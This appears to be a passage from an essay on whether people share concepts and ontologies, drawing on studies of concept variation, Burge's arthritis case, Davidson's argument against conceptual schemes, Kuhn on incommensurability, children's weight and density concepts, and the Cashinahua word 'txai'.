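A listener who shares the speaker's language avoids most of these problems. But two people can use the same words smoothly for a long time while thinking about entirely different things. Suppose Susan and Greg play a game in which they take turns to call out a letter from a to i, and neither may repeat a letter. Susan thinks of each letter as a number from 1 to 9, and thinks that a player wins by collecting three numbers that add up to 15. Greg is playing noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). He thinks of each letter as a square on a grid, and thinks that a player wins by getting three in a row. Greg's grid is on the left, with Susan's numbers in the same positions on the right:

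$$\begin{array}{|c|c|c|} \hline f & d & h \\ \hline e & c & a \\ \hline g & b & i \\ \hline \end{array} \qquad\qquad \begin{array}{|c|c|c|} \hline 2 & 7 & 6 \\ \hline 9 & 5 & 1 \\ \hline 4 & 3 & 8 \\ \hline \end{array}$$

Susan's numbers form a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. No other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 adds up to 15, so Susan's eight winning sets are exactly Greg's eight winning lines. Suppose Susan calls f, Greg calls i, and Susan calls h. Greg then calls d to block the top row, and Susan thinks he has taken the 7 she needed. Susan calls g, Greg blocks again with c, and Susan calls e. They agree that she has won, Susan because 2, 4 and 9 add up to 15, and Greg because she has filled the left-hand column.

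They could play for years without discovering the difference, unless one of them made a revealing mistake, such as overlooking a diagonal or adding up wrongly. Some questions from outside the game would also expose the difference. If asked "Are f and a next to each other?", Susan would say yes, because 2 comes after 1, and Greg would say no, because the two squares don't touch. "Is b even?" might not expose it. The even numbers are all in the corners, so if Greg, who isn't thinking about numbers, guessed that "even" meant "in a corner", he and Susan would agree about all nine letters.

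Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dimensions of Disagreement* that early astronomers who put the sun at the centre predicted much the same positions for the planets as those who put the earth there. Someone who asked them only for predictions would have missed the disagreement.

### Is a penguin more like a chicken or a whale?

People who talk about penguins presumably have more in common than Susan and Greg. Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to measure how much in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023). They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each of them one of ten animals or one of ten politicians. Someone assigned "penguin" saw each of the 36 possible pairs of the other nine animals twice, and each time chose the animal more similar to a penguin.

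People gave the same answer 88% of the time when a pair was repeated. But Marti and colleagues estimate that two people picked at random agree only 50% of the time on average, with a range of 33% to 62% depending on the word.

That second figure is puzzling. If a share $p$ of people choose one animal and the rest choose the other, the chance that two people match is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never below 50%. An average of 50% would mean that people split evenly on every question, including whether a finch is more like a robin or a whale, and 33% would be impossible. The researchers probably measured something stricter than the share of matching answers, in which case the 50% isn't directly comparable with the 88%.

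In their main analysis, which doesn't depend on the 50%, the researchers sorted people into groups with similar answers and counted each group as having one variant of the concept. They chose the grouping with a statistical method that balances simplicity against fit. Putting everyone into one group is simple but predicts individual answers badly, while giving everyone their own group fits the answers perfectly but explains nothing.

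The method is called a Chinese restaurant process because it resembles diners choosing tables. Suppose nine people form groups of six and three. Before using the tenth person's answers, the model assigns a 6 in 10 chance that this person belongs to the larger group, 3 in 10 to the smaller one, and 1 in 10 to a new group. It then adjusts these chances according to how well the answers fit each group. Unlike the consensus model, which assumes a single answer key, this model estimates how many keys there are.

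With up to 100 people per word, Marti and colleagues found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 for each politician. The number of variants alone doesn't show how often people differ, because nearly everyone might have the same one. If $s_k$ is the share of people with variant $k$, the chance that two random people have the same variant is:

$$\sum_k s_k^2$$

If ten variants of a concept are equally common, two people picked at random have a 10% chance of having the same one. If 80% of people have one variant and the rest are split equally among nine others, the chance is about 64%. Marti and colleagues' estimates ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. Celeste Kidd, one of the researchers, put the chance at around 12% for penguins in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*.

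A sample will miss some rare variants, so the researchers also borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If many variants turn up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. In the basic version, with $S$ variants in the sample, $f_1$ of them held by one person and $f_2$ by two people, the estimated total is roughly:

$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

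If a sample had ten variants, four held by only one person each and two held by two people each, the estimated total would be 14. The estimates for the real words went up to about 50.

These counts may be too low, as Marti and colleagues argue, because more questions could reveal more differences. They could also be too high. The model sets the rate at which two people with the same variant agree at 88%, because that is how often people gave the same answer when asked the same question twice. But they were asked both times in one session, and some may have remembered their first answer. If so, their judgements were less steady than they looked, and the model could have split up people whose answers differed only by chance.

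In a second experiment, 16 people listed adjectives for the animals or politicians, and 1,000 others answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Each person rated two animals or two politicians on 105 adjectives, twice. The results were similar, with 6 to 11 variants for each animal and 6 to 16 for each politician. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

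### Two thirds of people will agree with me

In the first experiment, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. They guessed about two thirds, almost regardless of the true figure, and even those whose answers almost nobody shared thought they were in the majority. Their guesses rose only when more than about 80% of people agreed with them.

Two thirds is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing about other people's answers, though Marti and colleagues call this a strong bias. Suppose every possible level of agreement seems equally likely beforehand. After $n$ people have answered, $k$ of them in a particular way, the best estimate of the share who would answer that way is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Someone who knows only their own answer has $k = n = 1$, which gives two thirds. Dawes defended the "false consensus" among students in much the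 same way.

More worryingly, the guesses hardly changed from question to question, so people couldn't tell which of their own answers were unusual. A listener who feels sure that a speaker means the same thing by a word may also be unable to tell when the speaker means something different.

### Different concepts or different beliefs?

People's different answers don't prove that they had different concepts. Two people may know the same facts about penguins but compare animals in different ways. Someone who goes by ancestry will say a penguin is more like a chicken than a whale, while someone who goes by where animals live might say the opposite. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity depends on what people are comparing, but they argue that different answers still show some underlying difference.

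That difference may have little to do with penguins. Duan and Lupyan asked similar questions in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (2023) and found that some people relied more than others on biological classification. The same people also tended to rely on classification when they compared manufactured objects. If Marti and colleagues' groups partly reflect a general habit like this, tallying variants for "penguin", "seal" and "whale" counts one difference three times. The habit can still matter in conversation, since Oktar and colleagues report that the differences Duan and Lupyan measured predicted communication failures.

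Disagreements about features often look like disagreements about facts. Kidd suggests that people differ over whether penguins are heavy because few of them have lifted one. One person may think penguins are heavy after watching them waddle, while another may think they are light after learning that birds have light skeletons. These two disagree about penguins, which they can do only if they mean the same birds. As with Davidson's yawl, an unexpected answer can come from an unusual belief or an unusual meaning. The two may also mean different things by "heavy", since one may mean heavy for a bird and the other heavy to carry.

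On some theories, a concept consists largely of a person's beliefs about the thing, so people with different beliefs have different concepts. But if every difference in belief counted, people would almost never share a concept, and it would be hard to say what they were disagreeing about. A defender could reply that concepts can overlap to varying degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three main views of what concepts are: mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects. If concepts are abstract objects, two people could grasp the same one through different mental representations, much as they can think of the same number in different ways.

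If a concept is a category for sorting things, the direct way to compare people's concepts is to see what they put in each category. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, asked 104 people questions such as whether dusk is day or night and whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child. They estimated about five variants for each word. However, they chose borderline cases to bring out disagreement, so the result doesn't show how often people differ over ordinary ones. Some questions also tested opinions, since two people who disagree about whether killing a murderer is justice may have the same concept of justice but different moral views.

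People's judgments also vary in clear cases. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), 253 people adjusted cartoon faces to look happy, sad or ambiguous, and 684 others rated the results. The raters disagreed more about whether a face looked positive or negative when it was ambiguous. But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the clearly happy faces, even after the researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale. This disagreement is fairly mild, because people can agree that a face is happy and differ over how happy it is.

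One way to separate meaning from belief is to give two people all the relevant facts. If both know that 27 of 50 villagers believe in ghosts, and only one accepts "most villagers believe in ghosts", they differ over what "most" means. *Are Semantic Representations Stable?* reviews studies that found such differences in how people use "most", "many" and "some", and concludes that they are systematic and not just careless answering. This test is harder to run on "ghost", because a sceptic and a believer don't agree on the facts.

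### Arthritis in the thigh

Two people may share a concept even when they sort things differently. In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), Tyler Burge imagines a man who has had arthritis for years. The man correctly believes that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the idea, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

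It is natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis, because he treats the doctor's answer as correcting something he believed about his illness. Someone who looked only at how he sorted ailments would conclude instead that he had a different concept, one that also covers ailments of the thigh.

Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, sensations and history, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for other ailments, including the one in his thigh. When this man says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is using the word correctly. Burge argues that he probably has no beliefs about arthritis, because nobody around him uses the word to mean arthritis and he has no other word for it. The two versions of the man are the same inside, so Burge concludes that what a person thinks depends partly on how their community uses words. The Internet Encyclopedia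 of Philosophy calls this position social externalism.

If Burge is right, people who use a word differently can still share a concept, as long as they would accept correction from the same authorities. Most of the people in Marti and colleagues' experiments would probably defer to a zoologist about which birds are penguins, no matter how similar they judged penguins and whales to be.

An opponent can say that the patient had a private concept that covered both joints and thighs, and that the doctor merely taught him the standard use of a word. His surprise doesn't rule this out, since people are also surprised to learn that they have been misusing a word. Seymour (1992), in *Les expériences de Burge et les contenus de pensée*, follows Brian Loar in arguing that the case affects only how we ordinarily report people's beliefs, not how cognitive psychology should classify their thoughts. To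 predict what the patient will do, we need to know his own category, because he will rub the same cream on his thigh in either community.

A listener can record both. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) uses Burge's later distinction between a public concept and a person's private "conception" of it. A conception may be partial or mistaken, but it still guides what the person infers and does. The patient's entry could read "arthritis; thinks it can occur outside the joints". In these terms, most of the differences Marti and colleagues found are probably in people's conceptions of penguins.

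This works less well for ghosts, because there are no specialists whom nearly everyone trusts to say what counts as one. Suppose the stranger thinks of the ghost as a recording in the walls, and the listener reads out a dictionary definition of a ghost as the spirit of a dead person. If the stranger says "then I suppose it isn't a ghost", they were using the public concept and had made a mistake. If they say the dictionary is wrong, the listener should write down the stranger's own definition.

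### Finding out what someone means

Sharing words may make people's concepts more alike. In *Mind Melds*, Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) asked students to arrange unfamiliar shapes, of two easily distinguished kinds, by similarity. Some students had first done a matching task in which they heard the kinds named "talp" and "gek", while others had done the same task with white noise in place of the names. The arrangements were more alike among the students who had heard the names. This is evidence that labels can bring people's categories closer together, at least when the things labelled are new to them.

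Evidence from everyday writing is less encouraging, but hard to interpret. *Centroid analysis* (Petrenco and Günther, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Brendan Johns compared the writing of 500 Reddit users and found that they used the same words with different meanings. The same person's meanings also varied by topic. Durstewitz and Buehler object that people choose which communities to write in and adapt their language to them, so differences in how they use a word needn't come from different concepts.

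Familiarity can also make listeners too confident. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intent more when listening to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect. Mandarin speakers did the opposite. The study didn't test people listening to their own language, but it suggests that listeners may be most likely to overlook a misunderstanding when the speech sounds familiar.

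Kidd advises asking "What do you mean?" That would end Susan and Greg's confusion, since Susan would say that f means two and Greg that it means the top left-hand square. For concrete words, people can also point. In Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words*, the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer says that two people who disagree about whether a penguin is black or white can look at one together. He thinks this becomes harder as words become more abstract. People's meanings may also vary more for abstract words. *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (Wang and Bi, 2021) compared 90 words across 20 adults and found that individual differences increased with abstractness.

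Asking for a definition seems to reveal much less about subtler differences. Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 people to complete sentences such as "A plant is…" for nine everyday concepts, including roses, jackets and chess. They used software that places sentences with similar meanings close together in a mathematical space. The participants also chose which of two descriptions better matched their idea of each concept. For a plant, one choice was between a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot.

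The researchers predicted that people would choose the description closer to their own definition. These predictions were correct 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on another participant's definition were correct 60.6% of the time, so using a person's own definition improved accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. People may have given dictionary-like definitions that left out what was distinctive about their own ideas, or the software may have missed those details.

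Durstewitz and Buehler also found that some people's definitions of a concept were consistently more distant from the rest than other people's were. These differences between people accounted for 65% to 73% of the variation in the distances between definitions, depending on the concept. They take this as evidence that individuals have stable concepts of their own. However, each person defined each concept only once, and an oddly worded definition would also be far from all the others. The researchers would need to ask the same people again to tell whether a person's concept was unusual or only the wording.

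## Can a speaker's concepts be too different for the method to work?

DelRivo's third precondition is an ontology shared at least in rough outline. It concerns larger gaps than a slight difference in what people mean by "penguin", which they can resolve by going to a zoo. One such gap is between the visiting physicist and a listener in the year 500 who has never heard of electrons. Some writers have claimed that gaps like this can separate whole communities, so that nobody could say in one community's words what the other believes.

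### The claim of deep difference

The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought that a language classifies and arranges experience for its speakers. In a passage Davidson quotes, Whorf writes that people won't form the same picture of the universe from the same evidence unless their languages are similar or "can in some way be calibrated". He thought that Hopi, a Native American language, contained a metaphysics too alien to calibrate with English.

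In 1962 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both called some pairs of scientific theories incommensurable, which means roughly that statements in one have no exact equivalent in the other. Carrier (2002), in *Incommensurability and empirical comparability*, finds four ideas in Kuhn's original use of the word: scientists on either side of a revolution have different concepts, work on different problems, judge solutions by different standards and perceive things differently. Feyerabend used it only for the failure of translation. According to Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, both men held that words such as "force", "mass" and "element" often change their meaning when the theory changes, and that nobody can then define every word of one theory using only the other theory's words.

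*On differentiation* (Smith, Carey and Wiser, 1985) gives an example from the history of physics. The seventeenth-century members of the Florentine Academy, who were the first to use thermometers systematically, had one concept where we have two, heat and temperature. Their concept covered both how hot a thing feels, which we connect with temperature, and what makes things boil, which we explain by heat. Joseph Black separated the two in the eighteenth century, and could then distinguish how much heat it takes to melt snow from the temperature at which water freezes. A translator who always writes "heat" for the Florentines' concept will get some of their sentences wrong, and so will one who always writes "temperature".

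### Davidson's argument

Davidson attacked the whole idea in a lecture of December 1973, "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme". (A conceptual scheme is the whole system of concepts with which a person or community describes the world.) He noticed that Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant, and that Kuhn was brilliant at describing old science in modern words. If they could do that, the differences couldn't be as extreme as they said. His argument runs roughly as follows:

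1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language. Speakers of two languages share a scheme if someone can translate each language into the other, so a scheme is in effect a set of intertranslatable languages.
2. Anyone with a different scheme must therefore speak a language that we can't translate into ours, either at all or in part.
3. We can't make sense of a language that we can't translate at all.
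4. Where only part of a language resists translation, nothing can force us to say that its speakers have different concepts and not just different beliefs.
5. So we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs are radically different from ours.

Davidson ties schemes to languages because it seems worse to him to imagine a mind that sorts the world with one set of categories while speaking a language that sorts it with another. He also thinks nobody can compare schemes from a neutral position, since a person can't temporarily give up language and keep thinking.

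A quick argument against a wholly untranslatable language is that any evidence that we can't interpret a creature's noises is also evidence that the noises aren't speech. Davidson thinks this is right but doesn't want to settle the question by definition, so he looks for another test of whether something is a language. People who believe in conceptual schemes alien to ours usually say that a language either organises or fits the world or our experience of it.

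Davidson replies that we can organise only what already has parts. A person can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but wouldn't know what to do if told to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. If a language organises experience, it must pick out such things as losing a button or stubbing a toe, which makes it a lot like ours.

Describing a conceptual scheme as something that fits the evidence doesn't help either. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but impossible to translate. Davidson doesn't think we understand truth apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that an adequate theory of truth for a language must imply a statement of a certain form for every sentence in it. *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth* (Goldberg 2012) gives a Spanish example: "La nieve es blanca"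 is true in Spanish if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the Spanish sentence. If nobody could translate a language, nobody could write the second half for its sentences, and we would have no idea what it meant to call them true.

Goldberg objects that a scheme might relate to the world in some third way that Davidson didn't consider. He also points out that Davidson doesn't need this part of the argument, because if we can't recognise even a partly alien scheme, we can't recognise a wholly alien one either.

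The argument about partial failure starts from the principle of charity, that an interpreter has to take speakers to be right about most things. The interpreter and the speaker will therefore agree on most things, and the interpreter can describe any remaining difference in two ways. Suppose the stranger on the train now thinks of the ghost as a recording in the walls. The listener could say that the stranger has an unusual concept of a ghost, or that the stranger has the usual concept and an unusual belief about what ghosts are. Davidson thinks no general principle or appeal to evidence can settle which description is right.

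Davidson later added a reason why the background of agreement has to be large. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), an interpreter works out what a remark is about by looking for something that causes both the remark and the interpreter's own response. The interpreter can therefore give content to a speaker's words only through things they both react to.

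Davidson says it would be equally wrong to conclude that all human beings share a single scheme. If we can't make sense of schemes being different, "neither can we intelligibly say that they are one". Goldberg disagrees, because we can talk about the set of all possible worlds without contrasting it with another such set. If every language is translatable into every other, we can likewise talk about the set of all languages and call it one scheme. Davidson himself had written that "even monotheists have religion". Goldberg's argument seems stronger, but a listener writing an inventory would do the same thing either way.

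### What the argument does to the third precondition

DelRivo presents a shared ontology as a condition that a speaker might fail to meet even if they are honest and have a language. If Davidson is right, a speaker's ontology can't differ from ours on a large scale, because anyone whose words we can interpret at all must agree with us about most things. The third precondition, a shared ontology, would then already be part of the second, having a language.

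A listener has to assume broad agreement in order to begin interpreting, and so will find it in anyone they manage to interpret. If a listener talks to villagers for a year and finds that they broadly share the listener's ontology, that is therefore not a discovery about the villagers. This suggests that a radical difference would be hard to detect, but Davidson makes the stronger claim that there is no hidden difference to miss, because what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning, as Goldberg quotes him, "is all there is to learn". Someone who thinks there can be facts about a mind that no speech or behaviour would reveal will accept the first claim and reject the second.

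Davidson quotes Quine's view that calling another way of talking radically different from ours only means that the translations don't come smoothly. Two translation manuals might both make the villagers right about most things, but one might need three exceptions and the other three hundred. The listener can use the number of exceptions as a rough measure of how different the villagers' concepts are from their own, although it depends partly on the translator's skill.

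The argument also allows smaller gaps. Davidson says we can be clear about breakdowns in translation when they are local enough, because what we have translated successfully helps us understand what went wrong. The physicist and the listener in the year 500 agree about copper, lamps and thunder, and Davidson can accept that only the physicist has the concept of an electron.

### Learning what one cannot translate

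Davidson's case against total failure depends on the claim that an untranslatable language would be unintelligible. Kuhn denies this, because he thinks people can learn a language they can't translate. In a later essay, he describes the translation he has in mind as almost mechanical. A manual lists which strings of words in one language can replace which strings in the other without turning truths into falsehoods. Two languages are incommensurable when no complete manual exists. Professional translators can still work between them, because they do something looser, and people can still learn both. Quine had argued that there will always be many equally good manuals. Kuhn thought that most of Quine's arguments could equally show that there is sometimes none.

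Sankey's *In Defence of Untranslatability* finds that two common objections to Kuhn both assume that understanding requires translation. One objection is that nobody can coherently claim to understand ideas from an untranslatable language. The other is that we can't coherently think of a speaker of such a language as having a language at all. Children are a good reason to doubt the assumption, since they learn their first language without another to translate it into. *Schemes and Rudiments*, which doesn't defend Whorf or Kuhn, also argues that Davidson's principle is incompatible with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages change.

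Davidson could answer that Kuhn's readers understand the old theories, and understand them in English. But a historian explains phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off, by teaching readers to use the word as those chemists did, not by replacing it with a modern one. Once readers have learned it, English has one more word, and Davidson can say that English now translates the old theory. His disagreement with Kuhn is partly about whether borrowing a word counts as translating it.

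Kuhn's reply refutes the assumption that we can understand only what we can translate. It doesn't show that a completely alien scheme is possible, because a person who has learned both vocabularies must have found enough common ground to learn the second. A listener and a speaker can therefore develop a shared ontology through conversation, even if they don't start with one. The listener in the year 500 has no word for an electron on the first day, but could acquire one over a few years of lessons with a patient physicist, though not in an afternoon's interview.

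### Is a scheme a language?

Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, denies the first step, that a scheme is a set of languages. Wang thinks Davidson attacks only one notion of a scheme, which Davidson took from Quine. According to Wang, nobody seriously thinks that all speakers of Chinese have one scheme and all speakers of English another. Wang holds that a scheme is what shapes people's beliefs, not a language or a list of sentences that its speakers hold true.

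Wang also rejects the idea that two schemes differ when one community holds true what the other holds false. His main example is a doctor trained in traditional Chinese medicine who says that an excess of yin in a person's spleen causes a painful spleen. Wang thinks a Western doctor wouldn't understand what this claim amounts to or how anyone could justify it, so the question of whether it is true wouldn't arise for her. Wang calls this a truth-value gap. He cites the philosopher Ian Hacking, who similarly said that we can't attach truth or falsehood to many of the sentences written by the Renaissance physician Paracelsus.

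The example is less clear than Wang makes it seem. When a doctor applies the claim about the spleen to a patient, it implies, in Quine's notation, that there is some yin and that the patient's spleen has too much of it. A Western doctor who is sure yin doesn't exist can call that false, just as the sceptic on the train can call it false that there is a ghost on the stairs. If she can't tell what would count as yin, she may not have learned enough Chinese medicine yet. She could follow her colleague around a clinic until she could predict the diagnoses, and she might still think none of them was true.

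Wang shows that Davidson hasn't refuted every version of the idea. A scheme could be a set of basic concepts within a language, and translating whole languages wouldn't tell us how many such sets there are. But Wang's own version is modest. He thinks human cultures share a layer of basic concepts, such as space, time and the identity of objects, and that more specialised schemes build on it. He admits that we need some way to tell different concepts from different beliefs, but offers only a blurred distinction, comparing concepts to a riverbed that shifts slowly and beliefs to the water that runs over it. Davidson's question about partial failure therefore remains, because when two communities disagree, someone still has to decide whether they differ in their concepts or their beliefs.

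Nevo (2004), in *In defence of a Dogma*, accuses Davidson of equivocating. Davidson infers from the absence of untranslatable languages that there are no alternative schemes, and Nevo draws counterexamples to this inference from Davidson's own work. According to Wang, Nevo argues that a single language can hold more than one scheme. If so, Nevo too denies that schemes correspond to languages.

Davidson's work contains a good candidate for such a case. Goldberg reports that Davidson once treated our descriptions of minds and our descriptions of physical things as two different schemes, because we can't reduce either vocabulary to the other. He soon changed his mind and said that they were two sets of concepts in one language. English speakers have one scheme if "scheme" means a whole translatable language, but at least two if it means a set of concepts that can't be defined in terms of another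 set. Showing that all languages are translatable doesn't rule out having two schemes in the second sense.

The charge seems fair against the general claim that nobody can make sense of alternative schemes. It gives Whorf little support, because a person who uses both vocabularies every day can understand both. It matters for inventories because it supports DelRivo's remark that an agent need not have exactly one ontology. A psychiatrist who sometimes talks about a patient's grief and sometimes about the patient's serotonin may need two inventories.

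### Heavy, and heavy for its size

Davidson's fourth step is that nothing can force us to decide whether a speaker differs from us in concepts or in beliefs. Whether that is true depends partly on evidence, which psychologists have looked for in children. Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder found that some children thought popcorn gets heavier when it pops, because it gets bigger. Children also predicted that a ball of wax and a ball of clay would weigh the same if they were the same size. Such a child might have a single concept that doesn't distinguish size from weight, or might have both concepts and wrongly believe that bigger things always weigh more.

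Smith and colleagues tried to tell these apart by testing 78 children aged 3 to 9. In one task, the children had to say which cubes would fit into a box. In another, they had to say which cubes would make a foam bridge collapse. A child with only one concept for size and weight should do worst on the cubes that were big and light or small and heavy.

The children could already tell size from weight. They made 11 mistakes in 624 answers about the box. They made more mistakes about the bridge, but fewer on the cubes where size and weight conflicted (10%) than on the others (14%). When the researchers later gave the same children a version of the wax and clay problem, most of those under 8 made Piaget's mistake much more often than they would have by guessing. Since they weren't confusing size with weight, their mistake must have come from a belief about how the two are related.

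Weight and density gave a different result. The researchers taught the children that steel things are heavier for their size than aluminium things, then handed them ten paper-wrapped blocks one at a time to sort into a steel family and an aluminium family. The smallest steel blocks weighed less than the largest aluminium ones, so a child who went by weight alone would get those wrong. The children sorted in these ways:

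| Age | By density | Sometimes by density, sometimes by weight | By weight | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 6% | 61% | 22% |
| 4 | 0% | 33% | 61% | 6% |
| 5 | 22% | 50% | 28% | 0% |
| 6–7 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 8–9 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

One of the mixed patterns shows the problem a translator would face. The child put a 72-gram steel block with the steel and a 164-gram aluminium block with the aluminium, so "heavy" can't have meant only "weighs a lot". But the child also put a 148-gram steel block with the aluminium and a 300-gram aluminium block with the steel, so "heavy" can't have meant only "dense" either.

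The order of the blocks affected how children with mixed patterns sorted them. When these children sorted a difficult block correctly, they had handled a block of similar size but different material an average of 1.8 turns earlier, compared with 3.1 turns when they sorted one incorrectly. A recent comparison seems to have brought "heavy for its size" to mind. The gap made no difference for children who always sorted by weight.

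In a third density task, the researchers showed children two cylinders and asked whether one was made of "a heavier kind of stuff". Three quarters of the 8- and 9-year-olds got every answer right, and younger children mostly chose whichever cylinder weighed more. Across all the density tasks, Smith and colleagues classified 46 of the 78 children as having a single concept for weight and density, including 15 of the 18 five-year-olds. Most of the oldest children had two concepts, and half of the 3- and 4-year-olds showed no sign of thinking about density.

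### Describing a concept one does not have

Adults have no word for a concept that is part weight and part density, so Smith and colleagues couldn't translate the children's "heavy" and described its parts instead. Calling something heavy always involves a comparison. A telephone can be heavy for a telephone, and a marble can be heavy for something that small. They proposed that the children's concept included both "heavy" and "heavy for its size", and that the situation determined which one a child used.

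The researchers follow Kuhn and decide whether two parts count as one concept by looking at how the child uses them in thinking. The parts form a single concept if the child never uses them separately and systematically, sometimes mixes them when thinking about the same thing, and has no beliefs about how they relate. If the child lacked the idea of density altogether, nothing like "heavy for its size" should appear in any task. On Kuhn's view, these undivided early concepts are not vague, though Piaget had described them as diffuse wholes. They work well until the child has to compare objects such as a small piece of steel and a large piece of aluminium.

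Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, cite this study and a 1991 paper by Carey as an example of real conceptual change, in which the old concept is absent from the later way of thinking. They list it with Black's separation of heat from temperature.

The results could also mean that a child has both concepts but finds it hard to judge weight in relation to size. When children held two blocks and had to say which was steel, they went by weight almost twice as often as when they sorted the same blocks one at a time, so the difficulty of the task clearly mattered. The researchers reply that the mistakes were too common to be slips. They also found the opposite mistake. When they asked which of two cylinders was heavier, 11 children gave answers that density seemed to have influenced, and 8 of those had shown a mixed concept in the density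 tasks. This is better evidence for a single concept, because a child who only struggled with density should have had no trouble with weight. But 11 children isn't many, and most of those 8 had just done a density task.

The same confusion appeared in a later study by TERC, an American education research organisation. TERC's *Density* reports that pupils starting third grade tended to confuse weight with density. In one task, described in TERC's *Distinguishing heavier from heavier kind of material*, children compared cylinders of equal size made of brass, aluminium and a hard plastic, and then had to judge the heaviness of the materials from pieces of different sizes.

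Children can lack a fact about something without having a different concept of it. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, argues that preschool children have a different concept of an animal from adults, partly because 4- and 5-year-olds typically don't realise that all animals have babies. On its own, this could just mean that they haven't learned that fact yet. The evidence for a conceptual difference is stronger for weight and density because it comes from the same children's answers across several tasks.

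Both Davidson and Kuhn could cite these results as support. As Davidson would expect, the researchers described the children's concept in ordinary English, and they could do it only because they and the children agreed about blocks, bridges and alligators. But no English word can replace the children's "heavy" in everything they say, which is what Kuhn meant by incommensurability. Davidson's claim that nothing can force us to choose between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs looks too strong, however. The tests gave good reasons to attribute the mistakes about size to a belief, and fairly good reasons to attribute the mistakes about density to a concept. Someone determined to describe every difference as one of belief could still do so, but their account of the children would be more complicated.

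The study also shows how the third precondition can fail without anyone noticing. A five-year-old who says one thing is heavier than another is honest, speaks English and is usually right. An adult would conclude that the child has the concept of weight, and would discover the mistake only by asking about pairs in which the heavier object is not the denser one.

### Brothers and brothers-in-law

Smith and colleagues had to discover that a familiar word stood for an unfamiliar concept. Viveiros de Castro (2004), in *Perspectival Anthropology and the Method of Controlled Equivocation*, thinks anthropologists should expect this everywhere. He calls it an equivocation when two parties use the same word for different things without noticing. He wants translators to keep such differences in view and thinks a good translation should change the translator's own concepts to make room for the foreign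 ones.

He takes the idea from a way of thinking he finds among many indigenous peoples of the Americas. On this view, jaguars see themselves as people and live as people do. What a jaguar calls manioc beer is what humans call blood. The jaguar and the human have the same concept, a proper drink for people, but they apply it to different things, so it would be a mistake to look for one drink that both are describing.

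Viveiros de Castro's best example is an ordinary mistranslation. The Brazilian musician Milton Nascimento spent two weeks with the Cashinahua, an Amazonian people who kept calling him and his companions *txai*. He named an album *Txai*, and a friend asked Viveiros de Castro for a sleeve note explaining that the word meant "brother". Viveiros de Castro replied that it could mean almost anything except "brother". A Cashinahua man uses *txai* for his cross-cousins (the children of his mother's brothers or his father's sisters), for his mother's father, and for any man whose sister he could marry. The nearest English word is "brother-in-law". He also uses it for friendly outsiders, but hardly ever for his own brother.

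Nascimento was right that the word was a welcome. A Portuguese or English speaker might call a stranger "brother" to be friendly, because brothers have their parents in common. Brothers-in-law are connected by their different relationships to the same woman, who is one man's sister and the other's wife. Viveiros de Castro thinks the Cashinahua use this second kind of connection as their model for dealing with strangers. A listener who wrote down "brother" would recognise the welcome but miss the idea behind it.

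Viveiros de Castro applies the same reasoning to the Shokleng of southern Brazil. In their myths, the first Shokleng carved jaguars and tapirs out of wood and painted them with the marks of their own ceremonial groups, which gave the animals their spots and stripes. The anthropologist Greg Urban interpreted this as a metaphor for the creation of the community. Viveiros de Castro objects that Urban kept his own division between nature, which is simply there, and society, which people make, while for the Shokleng it is nearly the other way round. As with *mana* and the Nuer twins, the difficulty is deciding which sentences are literal. But Viveiros de Castro admits that nobody knows whether the Shokleng would agree with Urban, and he only guesses that they wouldn't, whereas Keesing would have wanted someone to ask them.

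A more general objection to his proposal is that it would leave nobody able to tell a careful translation from a careless one. He says that an equivocation can't be resolved, because any attempt to describe one produces another at a higher level, without end. Yet his correction of "brother" is plainly an improvement, and he explains it with English words that readers understand, such as "sister", "wife" and "cousin". Anyone can check it by listening to whom a Cashinahua man on the Jordão river calls *txai*. The advice to watch for shared words with different meanings is good, and it works because people can check the differences one at a time. In the inventory, *txai* should have its own entry, with a list of the people a man uses it for and a note that his brother isn't one of them.

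## Can a language model be asked for its ontology?

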